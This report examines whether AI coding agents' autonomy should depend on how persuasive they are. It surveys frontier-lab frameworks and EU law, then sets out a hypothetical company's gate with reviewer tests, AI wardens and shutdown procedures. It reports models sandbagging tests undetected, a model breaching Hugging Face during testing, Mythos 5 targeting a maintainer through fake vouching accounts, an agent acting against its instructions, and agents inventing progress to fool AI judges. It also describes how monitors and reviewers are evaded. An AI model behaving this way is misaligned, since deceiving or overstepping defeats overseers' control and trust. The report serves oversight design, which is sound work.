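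One of OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 is a model that can plant subtle flaws in code that "survive expert review". This comes close to measuring q for a code reviewer, although the agent deceives the reviewer through the code itself rather than through anything it says about the code. GPT-6 Astra seems to have part of the Tier 2 ability, since it could underperform in tests undetected when OpenAI pushed it to.

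If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. Those could include taking away tools or requiring more approvals, but the framework doesn't require either or list permissions for each tier. OpenAI says most of these tiers are exploratory and may change substantially.

The harms in these frameworks are also far larger than most owners' losses. The 2026 framework includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, a much lower threshold than the hundreds of billions in the Preparedness Framework. But if a persuasive agent got a bad merge approved every week, and each one cost its owner $1 million, the owner would lose $52 million in a year without any single incident approaching $1 billion. A model can therefore be acceptable under OpenAI's framework and still be too persuasive for a particular company's reviewers.

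In 2025 OpenAI assigned part of the persuasion problem to its Model Spec, which also changed in late 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI's models are now supposed to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag signs that oversight has been compromised. They also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. Unless told otherwise, they should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation. The last rule addresses the excuse Anthropic's Mythos 5 gave when it targeted a real maintainer.

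However, users can now override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which was previously at the document's highest level. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he cites an answer from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that the change made no practical difference given what users could already do.

The Model Spec mainly affects the chance that a model tries to mislead its overseer. It doesn't limit how persuasive a model may be or reduce an agent's permissions if its model turns out to be very persuasive.

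OpenAI is also replacing parts of the Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) gives two reasons for stronger safeguards: early evidence that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing.

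OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the Preparedness Framework to conclude that Astra had reached the critical level. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. By November, OpenAI had separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

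One of the new safeguards applies to agents while they work. Constantin reports that classifiers now check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to the computing needed. Since 7 August, OpenAI has used this safeguard whenever Astra works with tools. Its use depends on which model is running and how capable that model is in general, not on a persuasion score.

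OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that broke into Hugging Face went unmonitored because the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rule that limits an agent's autonomy based on how well it persuades people could fail in the same way. If the owner underestimates that skill, the agent gets permissions the rule was supposed to withhold.

### Google's levels for manipulation and stealth

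Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen during interactions with the model and be likely to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory.

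Google classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning the danger comes from a person who uses the model to manipulate others. When a model reaches the framework's capability level for manipulation, Google recommends stronger protection for its weights. Before releasing the model outside the company, Google must also judge the remaining risk acceptable and support that judgement with a safety case. Its examples of safeguards include safety training, monitoring, user identity checks and action against abusive accounts.

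These release safeguards are mandatory only for external deployment, so Google could let a highly manipulative model work as an agent for its staff without applying them. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. But those measures do much less to protect an honest employee whom the model misleads.

Google says it doesn't demand even stronger security because harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself. Like OpenAI's explanation, these reasons apply better to a political campaign than to an approval that takes effect immediately.

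Google may also consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk. This is a reasonable factor in deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't help an owner choose an agent's permissions, because the agent is just as able to mislead a reviewer whether or not a competitor's agent could do the same.

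Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of one model against the manipulation level. The test had 610 participants: 421 talked to a model, and 189 read cards arguing for one side. Google told the model to persuade people and described manipulative tactics it could use. Google then measured changes in people's opinions and their willingness to sign a petition or donate.

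Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures but wasn't detectably better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the new model was not near the alert threshold for the manipulation level, but Kowal and colleagues think the sample was too small to show whether it had improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google also measured how often the models used manipulative tactics. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when asked only to help a user make a decision. The second increase should concern an owner most, because nobody had asked the model to change the user's mind. But the level is about misuse, so Google relies mainly on how effective the manipulation is, and the increase didn't bring the model closer to the threshold.

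Google has since expanded its manipulation assessment. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about eleven pages to assessing the model against the manipulation level and about five to the equivalent assessment for weapons. The report still treats manipulation as misuse and covers loss of control in a separate chapter.

Another of Google's levels relates more closely to oversight. It covers stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to find and use details of the model's own situation). A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

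Once a model reaches that level, Google regularly assesses the risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside Google, such as building security systems or automating AI research. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and "limiting affordances" (restricting the model's tools and access). In this part of the framework, a measured ability can lead to fewer permissions.

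Google doesn't measure persuasion there, though. In one of its stealth tests, the model plays a customer support agent that has to resolve as many requests as possible while following certain rules. Breaking the rules saves time, but an automated system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the highest score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and when it can avoid them. It never has to convince a human supervisor that a check is unnecessary. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven on situational awareness.

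The definition of stealth is broad enough to include misleading a human reviewer, so Google could probably add a test for this without rewriting the level. Its framework would then come closer than any other company's to making an agent's autonomy depend on how well it can persuade people.

The Gemini 3 Pro report also shows how Google combines evidence about ability and behaviour. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth or situational awareness, but it accepted that deception might occasionally affect users of real agents. An agent's owner has to plan for that occasional deception even if Google is right about severe harm.

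### Anthropic, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the ability wasn't well enough understood. By 2026, it was testing for harmful manipulation and had more than one tier for it. In a simulated influence campaign, Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with the higher tier, but the company called the result inconclusive.

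That test is about a campaign against voters, so it has the same limits for an owner as Google's. Claude Code's permissions also work separately, through the user's settings and the classifier that checks the agent's actions.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has used a threshold for dishonesty. Its August 2025 risk management framework required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts pressure on models to say things they don't believe. This is a fixed score with a clear consequence, because xAI would not deploy a model that failed. But a limit of 50% is very lenient for an agent that reports on its own work, and lying under pressure isn't the same as lying successfully. xAI has also tested Grok models with MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word without noticing the attempt. That is closer to a test of manipulation, although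 the target is another model.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has a framework with two kinds of threshold. Crossing a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing a red line calls for suspending development or deployment. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at influencing people.

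"Controlled deployment" could include giving an agent fewer permissions, so the yellow line is one of the closer matches to an autonomy gate. But it would do little to help an owner choose between the models, because most of them crossed it. A threshold at the level of human experts has the same problem.

### Manipulation in European law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025. The code names four risks they have to assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the code. This helps explain why the framework covers manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its other framework.

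The code's description of harmful manipulation covers attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The second group could include an employee who controls a model's weights or a bank's payments. OpenAI's definition and examples concentrate on public opinion and democratic processes, so they give less attention to the manipulation of these decision-makers, which is the risk most relevant to oversight.

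The code requires developers to assess these risks and keep them at an acceptable level. Developers can consider a model's tools and how much human oversight it has, so restricting permissions would be one way to comply. The code doesn't set a persuasion score above which an agent must lose a particular permission.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when a technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Honest persuasion is still legal, however effective it is.

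Suppose a bank's coding agent falsely reports that every test passed, a reviewer approves the merge, and customers lose money. The report was deceptive, it changed the reviewer's decision, and the harm could be significant. But the technique may not count as "purposefully" deceptive if nobody designed the agent to lie. Even if the ban applied, it would forbid the deception but not determine what the agent should have been allowed to do.

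### Whether any of these rules is an autonomy gate

None of these rules makes an agent's permissions depend on a persuasion score. Company frameworks mostly govern how developers build, protect and release models. METR, for example, lists conditions for halting development among the elements company policies share. Permissions appear in the frameworks as one safeguard that developers can choose to use.

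The parts of a rule linking an agent's autonomy to its persuasiveness exist only separately. OpenAI's 2023 rule set a definite consequence for a persuasion score, but it was to withhold the whole model. Google's stealth level can lead to restrictions on an agent's tools, but its tests don't measure persuasion. An owner who wants to restrict an agent's tools based on its persuasiveness has to set that rule themselves and test the agent on their own reviewers, because developers test persuasion on members of the public or simulated targets.

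| Rule | What it measures or covers | Consequence | Effect on an agent's permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 persuasion levels | Persuasiveness compared with humans | No release at high; no further development at critical | None specified |
| OpenAI, 2025 Preparedness Framework | No persuasion category | None for persuasion alone | Restrictions are one possible safeguard for models with other dangerous abilities |
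| OpenAI, 2026 manipulation category | Influence campaigns, with no tiers | Mainly monitoring after release | None specified |
| OpenAI, 2026 loss-of-control tiers | Independent work, deception and unauthorised action | No deployment until the risk is acceptable | Possible, but left open |
| Google, manipulation level | Changes in beliefs and behaviour | Stronger security, and a safety case before external release | None specified |
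| Google, stealth level | Getting around oversight and understanding its own situation | Regular risk assessments, including internal use | Limits on tools and access are possible |
| Anthropic, manipulation tiers | Performance in a simulated influence campaign | Inconclusive result for Mythos 5.1 | Claude Code's permissions work separately |
| xAI, 2025 dishonesty limit | Lying under pressure | No deployment at 50% or more | None specified |
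| Shanghai AI Laboratory, yellow and red lines | Influence on people's opinions | Controlled deployment at yellow; suspension at red | Possible at yellow |
| EU Code of Practice | Manipulation of populations or important decision-makers | The developer has to keep the risk acceptable | Possible, but left open |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulative or deceptive techniques | A ban | None specified |

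## How an autonomy gate would work in practice

A company that wants an autonomy gate for its coding agent has to decide who tests the agent, whose judgement the test measures, who sets the permissions, and what happens when something goes wrong. OpenAI widens its models' access in steps and reviews each model before every step, but it has no gate based on persuasion.

### Staged review at OpenAI

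On 18 November 2026, OpenAI explained how it manages its most capable models from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages. During research, a model trains and works in sealed environments with no internet connection. OpenAI's staff then use it for their ordinary work, and finally OpenAI releases it to the public. The model must pass one safety review before staff use it and another before release, and each review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

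OpenAI regards letting staff use the model as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around safety restrictions, how it behaves on replayed coding tasks, and how easy it is to monitor. Staff who use the model for coding generally have to turn on Auto-review, which sends risky-looking actions back to them.

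Before release, outside testers examine the most capable models, and OpenAI reviews the alerts its monitoring raised during staff use. Staff use therefore provides evidence for the release decision. A company could do something similar on a small scale by letting a coding agent work on an unimportant project for a month before deciding whether to allow it on important ones. A month without problems would be weak evidence about how the agent would handle harder work, but problems during that month would be very informative.

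OpenAI also separates the people who assess a model from those who decide on its safeguards. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group works from two documents, one on what the model can do and one on how well the safeguards work. A persuasion gate needs both, because a very persuasive agent may be acceptable if it has no way to persuade its reviewers.

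### Testing the agent on its own reviewers

A hypothetical company processes card payments and employs 40 programmers. It wants to use a coding agent and has to decide what the agent may do alone. All figures for this company are invented.

The company's security team runs the test, because the team that wants the agent would want a low score. The agent's developer can't run it alone, since q, the chance that an overseer gives in to a bad request, depends on both the company's reviewers and the model. A larger company might bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company in November 2026, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest and disputes.

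The security team warns the programmers that it will plant faulty changes in their code reviews over the next two months, much as companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Each programmer gets ten faulty changes, mixed with sound ones, and the security team makes sure none of the planted faults can reach the live system. The programmer can read the agent's messages and question it for half of the faulty changes, but sees only the code and the test results for the other half. The agent has instructions to argue for merging every change.

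Programmers approve 12 of 200 faulty changes (6%) when they see no messages and 28 of 200 (14%) when the agent argues its case. The 14% is the company's estimate of q, so it determines the permissions. The eight-point difference is the agent's persuasive effect, and it helps the company choose a remedy. If the rates had been 13% and 14%, restricting the agent's messages would have achieved almost nothing, and improving the company's automated tests would have been a better remedy. With only 200 reviews in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14 points.

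The security team also records how often programmers reject sound changes. Otherwise, reviewers who refused everything would get a perfect score.

The head of engineering then sets the agent's permissions based on the security team's written recommendation. Neither discusses the decision with the agent. If the agent could argue for more autonomy, the head of engineering would be another overseer it could try to persuade, and the test didn't measure how persuadable the head of engineering is.

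### Three tiers of permissions

The company decided what each result would mean before it ran the test. Its thresholds, like its other figures, are invented.

| Tier | Faulty changes that reviewers approve in the test | What the agent may do alone | What a merge requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extended | Less than 2% | Edit its own branches, run tests, and merge small fixes to internal tools | One reviewer for anything else |
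| Standard | 2% to 10% | Edit its own branches and run tests | One reviewer for internal tools, two for payment code |
| Restricted | More than 10% | Edit its own branches and run tests, on a copy with no customer data | Two reviewers who have no contact with the agent; no merges to payment code at all |

In every tier, the agent doesn't have the password to the live payment system and can't change its own permissions. At 14%, it starts in the restricted tier.

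The company considers an agent's persuasion score before letting it merge code without prior review, because programmers look over such merges afterwards and a persuasive agent might talk them out of reversing a bad one. But an unpersuasive agent can still write terrible code. The company therefore also requires a good record on code quality before it grants the extended tier, and it uses the persuasion test only to take that permission away.

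### Choosing a response to a high score

Requiring more approvals from the same reviewers won't help much if the agent can persuade them. The company's other options differ in how much protection they still provide after the agent has persuaded someone.

Fixed permission limits hold even if the agent has completely convinced its reviewer, as long as someone other than the reviewer controls the limits. At the payments company, a separate platform team controls them, and the agent has no way to contact that team. Giving every agent only the permissions its task needs would produce many of the same limits without a persuasion test.

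Approvers who never talk to the agent also remain useful after it has persuaded somebody else, because they read the code themselves and take the test results directly from the testing system. However, a programmer whom the agent has convinced may repeat its arguments to an approver, so the approver should record a decision before discussing the change with anyone. The agent can still influence approvers through the comments it writes in the code, and the code itself can mislead them, as it misled the student programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

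Requiring requests in a set format gives an agent fewer ways to persuade its reviewer, though it doesn't prevent persuasion. Zhou and colleagues describe how developers replace free-form exchanges between agents and other systems with explicit, machine-readable rules, including rules for permissions. The payments company does something similar for requests to people. Its form has fields for which files the change affects, which tests passed, how to undo the change, and what the agent is unsure about, but none for how many colleagues are waiting. The testing system fills in the test results because a form alone wouldn't stop the agent from entering false ones.

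The form also lists any earlier refusals of the same request, because a series of requests can add up to something that no reviewer would have approved as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that monitoring single actions was no longer enough for a model that worked for days, so OpenAI began to monitor the whole course of its work.

Caps on message length and speed let an agent argue, but less overwhelmingly. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, they removed AI's lead over coached debaters, although the slowed AI still persuaded people about as much as those debaters did. A capped agent is therefore more like a skilled human advocate, and a company should still expect it to win sometimes. The cap should apply to the whole request rather than to each message, so that the agent can't get around it by splitting a long argument into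 several messages.

The payments company combines these last two measures. It replaces free conversation with the form, allows 150 words of explanation per request, and then repeats the test. Programmers now approve 28 of 400 faulty changes, or 7%. Even the upper end of the plausible range is just under 10%, so the company moves the agent to the standard tier.

The form can't get the agent into the extended tier, because programmers approved 6% of the faulty changes when they saw no messages. To get below 2%, the company would have to make faults easier to find, for example by writing better tests or having another model look for an input that makes the code fail.

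### When a second approver helps

The standard tier requires two reviewers for payment code. How much protection the second one adds depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that an agent can get each of reviewers A and B to approve a bad change 10% of the time. The chance that it gets past both is

P(both approve) = P(A approves) × P(B approves, given that A approved)

If the reviewers' errors are independent, B is no more likely than usual to be wrong about the changes that got past A. The chance that both approve a bad change is then 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If the same argument persuades both reviewers, B approves every bad change that A approves, so the chance stays at 10% and the second approver adds delay but no safety.

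Most pairs of reviewers will be somewhere in between. If B approves a third of the bad changes that got past A, the agent gets past both 3.3% of the time. That is a threefold improvement, rather than the tenfold one a company might expect from adding a person.

Keeping the reviewers apart prevents one from persuading the other, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because some faults are harder to see. Suppose that 20% of bad changes contain a subtle fault that each reviewer misses half the time, and that both reviewers always catch the rest. Each reviewer then approves 10% of bad changes (0.20 × 0.50). Even with no contact between them, both approve 5% (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50), five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

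Two reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes if they look at different evidence. At the payments company, one reviewer reads the agent's form and the code. The other gets only the code and the test results, and has a background in security rather than payments. They decide separately. One of the reviewers could be an AI model, but two copies of the same model would probably share many weaknesses.

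A company can measure how independent its two reviewers are by giving both the same planted faults and counting how many get past both. If each reviewer approves 10% of the faults and 6% get past both, hiring a third reviewer with the same training is unlikely to help much.

### AI wardens

A company can also give the reviewer an adviser during the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second model, called a warden, that reads a person's conversation with an AI agent and warns the person when it detects manipulation. The agent never sees the warnings. The warden can't block messages, overrule the person or read the agent's private reasoning.

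The experiment, published in May 2026, had 120 participants, only some of whom had a warden. Each took part in four conversations, two with an honest agent and two with an agent that had a hidden goal. In three of the conversations, participants chose a job candidate, an investment fund and a business strategy. In the fourth, a coding agent helped them set up a website. The honest agent asked for access to the files it needed, while the manipulative one tried to get access to the person's entire home directory.

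The manipulative agent got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 39 percentage points in the coding scenario but only 19 in the hiring scenario. The 19-point fall could be due to chance, since each scenario had only about 60 conversations with a manipulative agent.

The 65.4% may overstate the effect of persuasion, because some participants might have made the same choice without any pressure. The reduction is more informative, since it comes from comparing people who had a warden with similar people who didn't. It is a large effect for a simple safeguard. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary model with short instructions, and it was weaker than the agent it monitored.

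Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a model took the person's place. A weak warden cut the manipulative agent's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and a warden as capable as the agent cut it to 10.8%. The agent's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when it could send only a general warning. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice far more closely than real people did, so these results are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much one would help a human reviewer.

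The main problem with the warden is false alarms. It reduced good decisions in conversations with the honest agent by 8.6 points. In the hiring scenario, it often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the person. A warden might make the same mistake about a coding agent that fairly describes the drawbacks of a change. False alarms did less harm in the coding scenario, where people who hesitated to share a whole folder usually offered to share particular files instead.

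Bad requests are rare in ordinary work, so false alarms could easily outnumber successes. Suppose that ten of an agent's 1,000 requests are bad and that the warden has the same effects as in the experiment. It would prevent about 3.5 bad approvals, but also about 85 good decisions. The warden would be worth having if a bad approval is more than about 24 times as harmful as a lost good decision. A bad approval is probably that harmful in live payment code, but not in a practice project.

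Even with a warden, the manipulative agent won almost a third of the time, far above any threshold in the company's table. The participants were members of the public, and experienced programmers might do much better. Still, a warden that only advises can't help someone who has stopped listening to it. A company could make the warden's serious warnings binding, so that each one suspends the request and sends it to an approver who hasn't talked to the agent. Wachowiak and colleagues didn't test this, and each false alarm would delay a legitimate request and take up an approver's time.

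### Retests and expiry dates

The payments company grants permissions for a specific combination of model, tools, form and reviewers. The agent goes back to the restricted tier when the model is updated, when the agent gets a new tool that lets it contact people, or when several reviewers are replaced at once. It stays there until the security team has tested the new combination.

OpenAI uses similar triggers for its own safety reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 requires it to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or if new integrations increase the risk.

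The payments company also sets each permission to expire after six months. If nobody has retested the agent by then, it loses the permission. Without an expiry date, a busy security team could leave an agent with permissions it earned from reviewers who have since left.

A set date for the next test also helps with changes that nobody announces. Reviewers can become less careful while the model and the tools stay the same, so the security team keeps planting a few faults each month. One month's faults are too few to establish a precise approval rate, but if programmers approve four out of ten planted faults, the team doesn't need to wait for the scheduled test.

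### Withdrawing permissions after an incident

In 2026, OpenAI paused its staff's access to a model after several incidents, and later restored some access. Staff had been trying out the model, which could work alone for very long periods. In one incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but it also published them on GitHub. OpenAI responded to the incidents by building new tests from the failures, training the model to follow its instructions for longer, and adding monitoring that could pause its work.

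Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is a good pattern for a gate, although a persuasion incident is harder to replay. The company can reproduce the request, but the reviewer who was persuaded has learned from the mistake, so the test needs new reviewers.

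How quickly an agent is stopped depends on who has to decide. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring detected in less than 15 minutes that a research agent had sent questions to an outside chatbot. A person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. Almost all of the delay came after the alarm. OpenAI's systems now halt such work automatically when they detect internet access, and a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The models also stop if that control fails.

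Similarly, OpenAI's staff halt the process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Halting by default is especially useful against persuasion, because an agent gains nothing by keeping its overseers undecided.

Who can restart the agent matters as much as who can stop it. In OpenAI's system for long-running models, the monitor can pause a session, and the user can then review the session and let it continue. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms about commands, but when manipulation is suspected, the agent may already have persuaded the user. At the payments company, any programmer can stop the agent, but only the security team can restart it, and the team reads the logs before anything the agent has written about the incident.

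The agent then returns to the restricted tier and regains permissions one tier at a time. The company does this even if a reviewer caught the bad request and no harm followed. OpenAI likewise investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm. If the company waited for losses, it would learn from only the small share of attempts that succeed.

### What the gate costs

The most visible drawback is slower work. Suppose the agent makes 300 changes to payment code each month, three of them contain a serious fault, and each fault costs $50,000 if it gets through. With one reviewer, who approves 7% of faulty changes, the expected loss is $10,500 a month (3 × 0.07 × $50,000). A second reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each change adds 75 hours of work a month, which costs $7,500 at $100 an hour.

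The second reviewer costs $7,500 a month and has to catch at least 71% of the faults the first one missed to be worth the money. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer meets that threshold and the expected loss falls to $735. If the two always make the same mistakes, the second review doesn't reduce the loss at all. An owner can't tell whether a second reviewer is worthwhile without measuring how often both reviewers miss the same faults.

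Extra reviews also cause approval fatigue, which can cancel out their benefit. Suppose only six programmers know the payment code well enough to review it. Requiring a second approval doubles each programmer's load from 50 changes a month to 100, or about five every working day. If the extra work makes them careless, each might approve 10% of faulty changes instead of 7%. If subtle faults fool both reviewers, so that 5% of faulty changes still get both approvals, the second approval reduces the expected loss by only $3,000. The company would do better to require two reviewers for the riskiest fifth of changes and one for the rest.

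Monitoring causes interruptions of its own. OpenAI says that it deliberately made the first version of its safeguards for long-running models conservative, and that it has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary stops. The persuasion test takes time as well. Reviewing 400 faulty changes at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, not counting the time spent on the sound changes mixed in with them, and the company has to repeat the test at least twice a year.

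The hardest drawback to measure is the loss of explanation. Reviewers rely on an agent's account to understand an unfamiliar change, and a form with a 150-word limit weakens good arguments that need more space as well as bad ones.

Controlling when the reviewer reads the agent's explanation can preserve some of its benefit. The reviewer first reads the code and the test results and records a provisional decision, then reads the full explanation and may change that decision. If the reviewer switches from approval to rejection, the rejection stands, but if they switch from rejection to approval, the code goes to another approver who hasn't seen the explanation. The agent can then explain as much as it likes, and the company pays for a second review only when the agent has changed the reviewer's mind in its favour.

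This arrangement also gives the company monthly counts of how often the agent turns a rejection into an approval and how often the other approver disagrees. Because these counts come from real requests, the company would see a change in the agent's influence long before the next scheduled test.

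## Other grounds for granting autonomy

A persuasion gate takes reviewers hundreds of hours a year and measures only one way an agent can go wrong. The payments company could instead set the agent's permissions by how well it has worked so far, how much damage it could do, or how often it tries to mislead anyone. It could also rule out some kinds of autonomy whatever the evidence.

### A good record

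Employers usually give new staff more responsibility as they prove reliable. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says agents should likewise earn their autonomy instead of starting with it.

An agent's track record covers every kind of mistake, including those nobody thought to test for, and it comes from the agent's actual job. Suppose the agent has made 600 small fixes to internal tools, and none has caused an outage. If the next fixes are similar, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of them will cause one (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This record is better evidence than a persuasion test for deciding whether the agent may merge such fixes on its own.

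A record is much less reliable when it consists of people's judgements. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 code changes, 50 of them faulty. Reviewers approve 14% of the less persuasive agent's faulty changes and 50% of the more persuasive agent's. A company that counts only the faults reviewers catch would record 43 for the less persuasive agent and 25 for the other. If it relied on this record, it would give more autonomy to the agent that got more faulty code past reviewers.

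*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports a similar effect with AI judges. The researchers gave 50 web tasks, such as booking and shopping, to two agents that used the same model. They told one to describe problems faithfully and the other to sound confident and treat problems as minor. Both agents completed nearly the same share of tasks, but two AI judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points.

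Those instructions could also have changed what the agents did, so the researchers rewrote the reasoning in 800 records of agents' work, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one record, an agent had clicked on 31 March instead of 30 March. The judge caught the mistake at first, but passed the agent after the researchers added a false claim that the site had confirmed the right date. Inventing progress in this way raised the share of failed tasks that GPT-4o and another judge accepted by 20 to 30 percentage points. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the reasoning reduced its increase from 27 points to 18. These are old models, and the judges that were better at interpreting screenshots were harder to fool.

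An agent can also invent people to vouch for it. According to The Decoder, one of Mythos 5's fake accounts in the July 2026 incident claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for its supposedly independent review.

The company can avoid most of this by counting only outcomes the agent has no chance to describe, such as outages and failures in tests it can't edit. This works for faults that show up within days. A hidden security flaw could leave the record clean for years, and so could an agent that behaves well until it has the permission it wants.

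A record may also stop being relevant when the model changes. AISI judged the risk of open internet access acceptable in its tests of earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. A good record can even make reviewers less careful. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a system is usually right, people are more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

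### What the agent could damage

The company doesn't need to know how persuasive an agent is if the agent can't do much harm. Stix and colleagues recommend starting from the possible harm because they think capability thresholds aren't ready to prevent a loss of control. Researchers don't agree on which abilities could cause such a loss, or how much of each would be dangerous. For example, the International AI Safety Report lists persuasion among the relevant abilities, but the corresponding list in the EU's code doesn't include it. Abilities could also be dangerous in combination even if none crosses its own threshold.

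Stix and colleagues concentrate instead on three things that people can control from outside the model:

- The deployment context is the agent's job and the place where it does it. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets.
- Affordances are the resources through which the agent can affect the world, such as an email system or an internet connection.
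- Permissions determine what the agent may do with those resources. An agent might be able to read a social media site without having permission to post on it.

For each affordance, the owner asks whether the job requires it, works out everything the agent could do with it, and uses permissions to rule out as much of that as possible. The payments company's agent needs the code and the testing system to fix bugs, but it doesn't need email. The company loses almost nothing by removing email, and doing so protects everyone the agent might have written to, however persuasive it is. The agent also can't avoid the restriction by hiding its abilities in a test.

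This approach is especially useful when some actions are reversible and others aren't. The company can usually undo a merge in minutes, but it can't recall customer data after a leak. It could therefore let a very persuasive agent merge code on an internal tool without giving it access to customer data.

The approach is less helpful when the job requires a dangerous permission. An agent that handles refunds has to be able to send money, and a limit on each refund only reduces the harm it could do. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to give agents more access as they become more useful.

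Their other main worry is that future models will persuade people to loosen the limits. An agent might ask to read a log, then to restart a service, then for the password the restart requires, each time with a good reason. An employee who knows little about the system might agree to all three. So even a company that sets permissions entirely by possible harm needs to know how persuasive the agent is when deciding who may change them.

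### Whether the agent tries to mislead anyone

Companies don't normally restrict honest employees for being eloquent. Similarly, an agent that never tries to mislead its overseer should keep its permissions however persuasive it is. In the risk formula a × q × H, the risk is zero if a, the chance of a bad request, is zero. Basing autonomy on an agent's disposition would also reward developers for making models more honest, whereas basing it on persuasive skill might reward them for making models less articulate.

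Some evidence supports such trust. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to take part in safety research.

Anthropic has already used a check on a model's disposition to control access to it. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company introduced a 24-hour alignment review before its staff could use Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, more widely as an agent. A review like this can catch frequent misbehaviour, but a clean result doesn't rule out rare lapses.

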